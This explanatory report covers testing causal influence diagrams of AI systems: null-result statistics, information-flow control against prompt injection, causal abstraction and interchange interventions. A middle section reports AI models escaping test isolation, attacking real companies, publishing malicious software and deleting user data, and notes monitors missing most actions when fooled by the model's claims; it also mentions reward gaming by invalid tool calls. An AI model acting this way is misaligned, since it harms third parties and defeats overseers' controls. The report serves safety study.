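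A fixed, hand-written reward rule, such as one point for each software test passed, meets the condition more easily. But the rule may stay fixed only within one training run. When Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls, Cursor changed how it computed the reward, so the reward rule for later versions depended on the policy an earlier version had learned.

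## Can any test show that an arrow is rightly missing?

When analysts draw reassuring conclusions from a causal influence diagram, they rely on its missing arrows. Showing that an arrow is rightly missing is much harder than showing that one belongs. If changing a recommender's posts changes a user's opinion in one well-controlled trial, the diagram needs a path from posts to opinions. Even if nothing happens in a thousand trials, the effect may still exist, because it could be rarer than one in a thousand, too small to measure, or limited to conditions that nobody tried.

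### What null results can establish

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study AI agents that coordinate several software modules, such as one for payments and one for shipping. Their method keeps an arrow between two modules after detecting a single response. A trial reveals a true arrow only if the first module changes, with probability q, and the method then detects the second module's response, with probability r. The chance that N independent trials all miss the arrow is (1 − qr)^N. If qr is 1%, about 300 trials reduce this chance to 5%.

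The guarantee assumes that q and r are both above zero. If the first module never changes, or the method cannot detect the response, no number of trials will reveal the arrow. Null results alone cannot establish whether the assumption holds.

The same calculation limits how common an unseen effect can be. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. If an effect occurs with probability p in each trial, then n independent trials all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

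$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one effect more than 95% of the time. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, even a low limit leaves room for many effects:

| Trials without an effect | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence | Effects per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
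| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For the agent to have a 95% chance of going a whole day without an effect, the rate would have to be below about one in 20 million. Establishing that would take about 58 million null trials. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the limit after 300 null trials is about 1.5%.

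*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were recorded, and to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an agent's monitors catch only one effect in ten, 3,000 trials with no detected effect put an upper limit of 1% on the effect's rate, ten times the figure in the table. The monitors may catch even fewer effects if the agent can influence its own logs.

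### Contexts that nobody sampled

The limit applies only to the conditions under which the trials were run. Suppose an agent affects outside systems only when its usual method for a task fails, which in use happens in one action in a thousand, or a thousand times a day. If the testers never make that method fail, they will see no effect however many trials they run.

Sampling trials at random from real use helps, but not much with rare situations. A random sample of 3,000 actions would include about three in which the usual way failed, and would have a 5% chance of including none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers also apply the rule of three within subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The rule is too crude for a subgroup of three. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%.

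Testers can instead cover each context deliberately. In the earlier example of ten two-valued variables, the eight outside the pair being tested have 256 possible settings. Bounding the effect at 1% in each setting takes 300 trials per setting, or 76,800 in total. These trials still don't cover any variable that the testers didn't think to include.

### Effects too small to matter

The rule of three suits effects that either happen or don't, such as a message reaching an outside computer. Many effects are matters of degree. Posts might slightly change the share of users who are stirred up, and some users would be stirred up whatever they saw. A trial that finds no statistically significant difference between two groups of users may have been too small to detect one.

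An *equivalence test* requires evidence for the claim that there is no important effect. The analyst first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, then assumes that the effect is at least that large in one direction or the other. The analyst rejects this assumption only if the data make it implausible. In the usual version, that means the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin.

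Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and about half of users are stirred up anyway. Even if the test found identical rates in the two groups, each group would need about 13,500 users for the result to pass. For an 80% chance of passing when posts truly have no effect, each would need about 43,000. A margin of a tenth of a point would require a hundred times as many users.

Passing the test shows only that the average effect is probably smaller than the margin, so the arrow may still exist. In the invented recommender, a stirred-up user clicks three more times, so an effect of up to one percentage point adds at most 0.03 clicks per user. That is a useful limit on how much the system could gain by changing opinions. But a system choosing between two otherwise equal posts would still pick the one that stirred up more people, and one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people.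 Effects that raise some users' opinions and lower others' could also cancel out in the average, as in the earlier coin example.

### Proving that software blocks an influence

Engineers can sometimes prove, without sampling, that no path exists. In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *non-interference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For data, this means that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs. A causal diagram of such a program would have no path from those inputs to those outputs. Because the proof is based on the program's rules, it covers every possible input.

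*Information-flow control* enforces such a separation by labelling data. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive the data are, and integrity labels record how trustworthy they are (*SPA*, 2026). Anything the program computes from labelled data inherits the labels, and the system checks those labels before it allows an action.

Language models make this harder because nobody can trace exactly which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore label each answer as if everything the model had read influenced it. Their system, FIDES, then checks the labels before each tool call. For example, it can stop a model that has read an untrusted email from sending a message. The designers don't have to understand the model's inner workings, because FIDES blocks the influence after it leaves the model. With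 suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data that agents read.

Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy* for FIDES rather than the stronger property of full non-interference. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from passing secret data directly to places where outsiders can see it. If an agent reads a confidential diagnosis and then books a specialist, anyone who can see the booking may still learn something about the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues argue that full non-interference would be too restrictive, because an agent that might have read something secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders can see.

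Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a computer-checked proof of non-interference for a programming language designed for AI agents. Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. If only the secret inputs change, the probabilities of the public results must stay the same, except that secrets may influence whether the program finishes. If 2% of runs never finish, whichever secret the program holds, the probability of any public result can differ between secrets by at most two percentage points. The theorem also covers agents that write and run their own code.

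Enforcing these guarantees can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Garby and colleagues ran an earlier system called CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed about 70% of them with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes need to release selected secrets or follow outside documents, so designers allow controlled exceptions. Each exception allows some influence that the labels would otherwise block. Garby and colleagues' own agent can relabel some untrusted data as trusted. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem does not rule out such failures because it does not protect against data the agent chooses to trust.

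Systems with many agents are harder to control. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that dividing work among more agents limits how far labels spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents can have 90 one-way connections, and a hundred can have 9,900.

### Influences outside the proof

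A proof about software covers only the part of the system it describes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tracked information inside the program that ran the agent's code, but not in the loop outside it that restarted failed runs. A secret could determine whether the security check blocked a run, so each attempt could reveal one yes-or-no answer about the secret. Twenty such answers are enough to identify a six-digit number.

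Other assumptions concern the tools. *APPA* (2026) lists what its users have to trust, including the program that enforces the rules and the descriptions of what each tool does. Its guarantee doesn't cover faulty outside tools or information that leaks through timing. For example, two programs on the same processor may slow each other down, so delays in one can reveal something about what the other is doing. An employee could also read an agent's confidential summary and repeat it in a public email.

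A proof could show that the code computing the recommender's reward never reads a user's current opinion, but not that posts leave opinions unchanged, because that influence occurs in people, outside the code. It also would not rule out the problem with the learned click model, where past users' changed opinions had already shaped the training data.

Network isolation removes the arrow from an agent's actions to outside computers by leaving no connection between them. This can fail if the agent creates a connection or if one was already open. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that a connection had been open without anyone knowing.

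### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into the computer systems of fictional companies, in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. It told the models they had no internet access, so a diagram of the intended test would have had no arrow from the models' actions to any real company's systems. Anthropic relied on that missing arrow when it ran the models without the misuse safeguards in its released products. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

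Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, which its first search had missed. Seven runs, involving four models, had gained unauthorised access to real systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database.
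- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It took user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and could not, and then broke into a third party's system.

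The first review found six such runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same evaluation, so they were not independent. Even if they had been independent, a random check of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of finding no intrusion. Context also mattered, since in three of the four incidents the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its intended target. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

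Checking the connection directly would have been far more efficient than waiting for a model to use it, because one successful connection from an affected machine to the internet would have shown that the arrow existed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment and now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access.

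The investigation also shows how a null result can mislead when the intervention is too weak. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models described the real internet as part of a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as it had without those signs. Someone relying on this result alone might have left out any arrow from evidence that the internet was real to the model's actions.

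But when the researchers added a statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

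After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe or worse. How much this rules out depends on what share of incidents the scan would catch. It found all four known incidents, but a scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also tested an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

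Anthropic now also advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was a claim that an arrow was missing, which was false if anyone had misconfigured the environment. The model can follow the new instruction whether or not the connection exists.

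## When does a simple diagram count as accurate for a complex system?

The recommender's diagram has a single variable for a user's opinion, but people hold many attitudes, and the network that chooses the posts may have billions of parameters. Any diagram an analyst can read leaves out nearly all of this detail. It can still be accurate if the simplification preserves the effects of interventions.

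### Two routes to the same answer

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one. Suppose an analyst has a detailed model, L, and a simple one, H. A map τ turns each state of L into a state of H, and a second map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. To find the effect of an intervention i in simple terms, the analyst can intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result. Alternatively, they can simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model. H is accurate if both routes always lead to the same answer:

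$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition does not determine where in the detailed model each simple variable is located. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, which locates each simple variable in its own group of detailed variables. The groups do not overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to no group.

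Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that compares two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1. It outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. The network has thirteen variables, but a logic circuit with seven describes it accurately. One of the circuit's variables records whether the first pair, x₁ and x₂, matches. It corresponds to two units in the network, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) and are both 0 only when the pair matches. Another two units do the same for the second pair. Four units later in the network have no counterpart in the circuit.

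### One score for two attitudes

The condition can fail even in a very small model. Suppose a user's opinion score is the sum of two attitudes, A and B, each 0 or 1, and the user clicks with probability 0.2 + 0.3A:

| A | B | Opinion score | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

An experimenter can set the score to 1 by giving the user attitude A without B, or B without A. The click probability is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A diagram with only the opinion score represents both as the same intervention, so it can't give the correct click probability for both. If the users who naturally score 1 are split evenly between the two attitudes, their observed click rate is 0.35, which neither intervention would produce.

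In an example from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently. They call lowering the total an *ambiguous manipulation* because its effect depends on which kind a treatment lowers.

This ambiguity can produce wrong conclusions about incentives in either direction. Suppose the recommender's posts change only attitude B, which does not affect clicks. One experiment shows that posts change the opinion score. Another changes users' scores through attitude A and shows that clicks change as a result. The experiments support both arrows on the path from posts through opinion to clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on opinion. But the recommender has nothing to gain from changing opinions, because it can change only attitude B.

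Suppose a post replaces attitude B with attitude A. The user's score stays at 1, but the click probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An experiment would find that the post has no effect on the opinion score, so the analyst would draw an arrow directly from posts to clicks. The diagram would admit no control incentive on opinion, even though the recommender gained those clicks entirely by changing the user's attitudes. The theorem about missing paths still holds, since the recommender has no incentive to change the *score*. The analyst wrongly assumed that the score covered everything that matters about users' attitudes.

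The modeller can avoid the problem by using separate variables for A and B, or by dropping B if nobody cares about it. They can also limit the diagram to cases where the opinion score works, such as when B is 0 for every user and only A changes. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this kind of limit explicit by judging an abstraction against a stated set of interventions and environments. A diagram that is accurate for the posts a recommender shows today may therefore be inaccurate for a new kind of post that affects a different attitude.

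Small mismatches may not matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows the simple model's output to differ from the detailed one's by less than a chosen amount. If the click probability were 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.28B, setting the score to 1 would give 0.5 when only A is 1 and 0.48 when only B is 1. A diagram that used 0.49 would be off by 0.01 either way. That would be accurate enough to compare posts whose click rates differ by ten percentage points, but not posts that differ by half a point.

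### How the choice of variables changes the labels

The choice of variables also affects which ones count as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, their method labels those causes as utilities. If the model omits a decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the method labels those variables as decisions.

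In the example of the mouse on the ice, suppose the model leaves out the cheese, which is usually on the right. The mouse still changes its policy when it learns that the ice has changed, but its position has no further effects in the model, so the test for a terminal edge indicates that the mouse values its position for its own sake. When the model includes the cheese, the same test indicates that position is only a means to an end.

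The smaller model correctly predicts how the mouse adapts to new ice while the cheese stays where it is. But it cannot represent moving the cheese, which would show why the mouse goes right. A utility label can therefore be accurate for the interventions a model includes and wrong for others.

A company may reward its recommender for clicks only because clicks bring in advertising revenue. If they stopped bringing in revenue, its engineers would probably change the reward and retrain the recommender. A diagram of the recommender and its training process can reasonably treat clicks as the utility. In a diagram that also includes the company, revenue would be a better candidate for the utility, and clicks would be a chance node leading to it.

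Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing variables:

- The variables should represent things the analyst cares about, either because an agent could use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves.
- It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, and the same applies to its mechanism.
- Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping.
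- No value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

The opinion score fails the second requirement, because "set the score to 1" does not specify what to change. Adding A and B to the diagram while keeping the score would violate the last requirement, because nobody can set the score to 2 while A is 0.

Kenton and colleagues also warn that the level of detail can determine whether the method finds any agents. More detail does not always help, since their coarser diagram of the actor-critic system showed control incentives that the detailed one obscured.

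### Loops and changing arrows

The posts a recommender shows affect what users click on, and those clicks affect which posts it shows next. Because a causal influence diagram is acyclic, the modeller has to unroll this loop into separate variables for each round. With one post, one opinion and one click a day, a year takes 1,095 variables. The time steps also have to be short enough that no feedback occurs within a single step.

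A modeller who includes only one round can miss an incentive. In the cat and panda example, users click on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4. They always click on later panda posts, and they leave the site if they do not click. In a diagram with one post, the user's opinion changes only after the click, so there is no control incentive on opinion. With two posts, showing cats twice gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 clicks on average, and showing pandas twice gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Showing pandas is now the best policy, but only because the first panda post changes the user's opinion.

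Merging the rounds again to shrink the diagram can bring back the ambiguity. A cat post followed by a panda post yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 clicks, while the reverse order yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If a variable recorded only how many posts of each kind a user saw, the two orders would count as the same intervention.

Another option is to keep the loop and model only the state in which the system settles. Suppose the recommender sets the extremity of its posts, P, equal to that of the user's opinion, O, and the posts influence the opinion in turn. If O = 1 + 0.5P, both settle at 2. But if O = 1 + P, the equations have no solution, because each round raises O by 1. Other equations have several solutions, and the model then needs something more to determine which one occurs. Kenton and colleagues allow loops only between mechanisms, where multiple solutions can represent the equilibria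 of a game. Their ordinary variables must still form an acyclic graph.

Arrows can also appear or disappear over time. If the modeller knows when a change will happen, an unrolled diagram can have different arrows before and after it. But sometimes the change depends on what the agent does. For example, a coding agent might install a tool that lets it send email. The diagram then needs a variable for whether the tool is installed, and an arrow from the agent's later actions to other people's inboxes. That arrow has an effect only if the tool is installed. To be safe, the modeller has to include every arrow that could become active, which may leave few missing paths from which to draw reassuring conclusions.

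Some theoretical results avoid the problem by assumption. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices, but assumes that the environment's transition probabilities never change.

### Swapping activity between two runs

Researchers can test an abstraction of a trained network directly, because they can read and change any part of the network's internal activity. The usual method is the *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activity of the part that is supposed to represent some variable. They then run the network on another input, the base, but replace that part's activity with the recorded values. If the part does represent the variable, the output should change exactly as the simple model predicts.

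Suppose the base input to the network that compares pairs is (1, 1) and (0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the network outputs "no". In the source input, the second pair matches. When the researcher copies the activity of the two units for the second pair from the source run into the base run, the network outputs "yes". The circuit gives the same output when the researcher sets its variable for the second pair to "match". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, uses the standard score for such tests, *interchange intervention accuracy*. This is the proportion of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the simple model give the same output.

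The method could test part of the recommender's diagram. In the fuller version of the diagram, the system estimates the user's original opinion and uses that estimate to choose posts. A researcher could swap the network activity that seems to hold this estimate between two users and check whether the recommendations change accordingly. Geiger and colleagues note that interchange interventions are also used to compute natural indirect effects, which underlie the control incentive. These effects are hard to measure in people, but the swap takes only a few lines of code in a network.

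However, the swap shows only how the recommender works internally, so it could not reveal whether posts actually change users' opinions. It could still provide evidence about the system's beliefs, by showing that the network represents how posts affect opinions and uses that representation to choose posts.

Large networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so copying a few of them is not enough. *Distributed alignment search* looks for the variable in combinations of neurons instead. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how the method rotates the activity from the source and base runs into new coordinates, copies some of those coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back before the network continues. An optimiser adjusts the rotation, but not the network itself, until the swaps produce the outputs that the simple model predicts.

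### Mappings that can fit anything

Because the search is trained to produce a match, a match may reveal more about the search than about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function instead of just a rotation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps built from activity that real inputs produce. It also assumes that:

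1. the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
2. every layer preserves all the information about the input;
3. some activity in each layer can produce any given output;
4. the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match those of the algorithm.

The result depends largely on the second and third assumptions. Since each layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then produce activity that makes the rest of the network give that output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping did.

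Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice, even with networks that cannot do the task. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With flexible mappings, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models almost perfectly. In a larger version of the pair-comparison task, the mappings reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network.

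The most common reply is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply to linear mappings, such as rotations. In their tests on the largest language model, the scores of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some of it is stored in other ways. A researcher who rules out complicated mappings may therefore miss a variable that the network uses, though allowing them may produce a variable that it doesn't use.

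Another reply is to test the mapping on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. They describe the theorem's perfect match as an extreme form of overfitting, though some of their flexible mappings did generalise to other unseen inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They compare the problem to an older one in philosophy, where early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. Critics objected that almost any system would then perform almost any computation.

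Simple mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction of activity determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the two into one variable, and swapping that variable's value then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

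Suppose the neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The mapping uses a direction halfway between the neuron and the verb direction, so a swap shifts both values by half the difference between the two runs' sums. The base sentence is about a man, with values −3 and −1, which sum to −4. The source sentence is about a woman, with values +3 and −1, which sum to 2. The swap therefore adds 3 to each value in the base run. The verb direction moves from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The intervention has the predicted effect, but the unmodified model never uses gender to choose the verb.

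The paper calls such a variable a *parasite feature* and reports finding them in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. It concludes that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient. Others had raised a related concern about swaps that use normally inactive parts of a network's activity, meaning parts that usually have no effect. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using those parts is not a problem in itself. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to "use" a variable, which a high accuracy score does not settle.

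A researcher testing a causal influence diagram could at least add controls by fitting the same kind of mapping between the proposed diagram and an untrained network, and between a deliberately wrong diagram and the trained network. If these controls score as well as the original mapping, the original result is poor evidence for the proposed diagram. In the verb example, a good control would be the false rule that women take plural verbs.

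### Interpretability at the end of 2026

A full account of how a network works would make these tests easier to interpret, but leading research teams have moved away from that goal. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.

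One of Lindsey's reasons for inspecting models' internal activity is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This makes inspection more important, both for catching misbehaviour and for investigating its causes afterwards. Inspection might show that a model was considering how a user would react, but it is much harder to show that the model's decisions match a whole diagram.

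*I Can See Everything* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function. If that holds widely, researchers could often match a diagram's variables to individual neurons, with much less need for the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues criticise. They would still have to show that the network uses those neurons as the diagram requires. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

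## Can the causal structure be recovered from the agent's own choices?

A tester who cannot look inside a network can still observe its choices, and some choices depend on how the world works. Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has already received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep choosing well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a theorem that if an agent chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices determine a causal model of that environment.

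### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's measure of how well an agent chooses is *regret*, the gap between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. The changes are interventions that replace a variable's value with some function of that value, for example by fixing it at 1 or swapping 0 and 1. The tester can also mix two changes, applying one with probability q and the other otherwise, and can hide some of the agent's observations.

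If the agent is optimal under every such change, its policies determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect the utility. If its regret is never more than δ, the recovered probabilities may be wrong by an amount that grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, and weak arrows may go missing. The theorem also requires that:

1. the tester knows the utility function and has a list of the relevant variables, including all common causes;
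2. the agent's decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the utility;
3. the agent knows which change has occurred;
4. no single policy is optimal in every environment.

The agent does not have to observe all the variables. The result holds for almost all environments, but it can fail when, for example, a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility may then have no reason to respond to that variable.

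The second condition excludes the cases that matter most for incentives. It rules out every path from the decision through the environment to the utility, so the diagram cannot admit a control incentive on any feature of the environment. Classifying images usually meets the condition, but recommending posts that change users' opinions does not. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to cases that violate the condition.

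### Finding the point where a choice flips

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) give a small example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*. An agent sets D to 0 or 1 and earns a utility of 1 if D matches Y and 0 otherwise. (The paper writes the utility as "D AND Y", but its numbers fit the matching rule. Under AND, no change could make 0 a better choice than 1.) The tester wants to know whether another variable, X, affects Y.

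The tester first tells the agent that X will be 0, and the agent chooses 0. This shows that Y is then more likely to be 0 than 1, but not by how much. To measure that, the tester announces a mixture in which X is set to 0 with probability q, and Y is set to 1 otherwise. The agent chooses 0 when q is close to 1 and chooses 1 when q is close to 0. Its choice flips at q = 5/7, where the two options must be equally good. If p is the probability that Y is 0 when X is 0, choosing 0 succeeds with probability qp and choosing 1 succeeds with probability 1 − qp, so

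$$qp = 1 - qp \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{2q} = \frac{7}{10}$$

When X is set to 1, the agent chooses 1, so the tester mixes this change with one that sets Y to 0. The choice now flips at q = 5/9. By the same calculation, Y is 1 with probability 0.9. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 therefore lowers the probability that Y is 0 from 0.7 to 0.1, so the tester can conclude, without measuring Y, that the diagram needs an arrow from X to Y.

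An imperfect agent makes the flip less precise. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent may choose either option whenever their expected utilities differ by no more than 0.05. When X is 0, that happens when q is between about 0.68 and 0.75, so the tester could infer any value of p from 0.67 to 0.74. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the range, to between 0.64 and 0.78. The arrow in the example is strong enough to detect anyway, but a regret of 0.05 would hide it if X changed the probability only from 0.70 to 0.68.

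Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this procedure backwards through the diagram. Because the tester knows the utility function, flips in the agent's choice reveal the probabilities of the variables that directly affect utility. Once the tester knows these probabilities, further flips reveal the probabilities of those variables' causes, and so on. At each step the tester holds the variables outside the path fixed, much as in leave-one-out discovery.

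Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They reconstructed the graph and the joint probabilities from simulated policies, and compared the errors with those of random guessing at different levels of regret. The simulation showed that choices alone can reveal a causal relationship between hidden variables. However, two variables allow only three possible graphs, so this problem was much easier than recovering the diagram of a real system.

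### Agents that change their environment

In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, the agent's decision also affects X, so Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover it. The calculation still works because setting X from outside overrides the decision's effect on X. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves the general result for agents whose actions affect their environment and applies it to sequences of decisions. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out optimal policies for the other agents. In the two-agent example from Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier paper, the tester gives the second agent a fixed policy and treats its decision as an ordinary chance variable.

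The algorithm in that earlier paper requires the tester to know already which variables directly affect the utility, which variables the decision directly affects, and what else affects those variables. For the simple recommender, this information is the whole diagram, including both arrows that create the control incentive on opinion.

The algorithm would reveal more about causes upstream of the decision. In the fuller version of the recommender's diagram, it could find the arrow from a user's original opinion to the system's estimate of that opinion, and the response incentive depends on this arrow. But even a complete recovered model could be used to answer only questions about interventions, so it could not show whether the earlier mood example had a control incentive.

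### Two models of a medical AI

Richens and Everitt assume the tester can see the agent's policy under every change, including changes to variables that nobody could manipulate in practice. More often, observers have records from a single environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what those records reveal about the agent's choices in other environments. It assumes that the agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment.

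In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. The developers then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two models of how the treatments work fit the existing records equally well:

| Share of patients with a good outcome | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
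| Treatment 0, original patients | 40% | 40% |
| Treatment 1, original patients | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment 0, blood pressure fixed at 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1, blood pressure fixed at 1 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that acts on the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that acts on the second will choose treatment 0. Both models give the same frequency for each combination of blood pressure and outcome with each treatment, so no amount of data from the original patients can show which model the AI acts on.

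The uncertainty comes from patients whose blood pressure the second drug would change. Only 40% of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1. All of them did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. They might all do well or all do badly, so treatment 1 could succeed for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0, or up to 40 points worse.

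Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for predicting such choices. Observers can rule out a decision only if some alternative would still be better even if all the unseen cases favoured that decision as much as possible. In the medical example, suppose that 80% of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1 and the success rates stayed the same. Treatment 1 would then succeed for at least 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%, so observers could predict that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, observers can make this prediction whenever more than two-thirds of the original patients have a blood pressure of 1.

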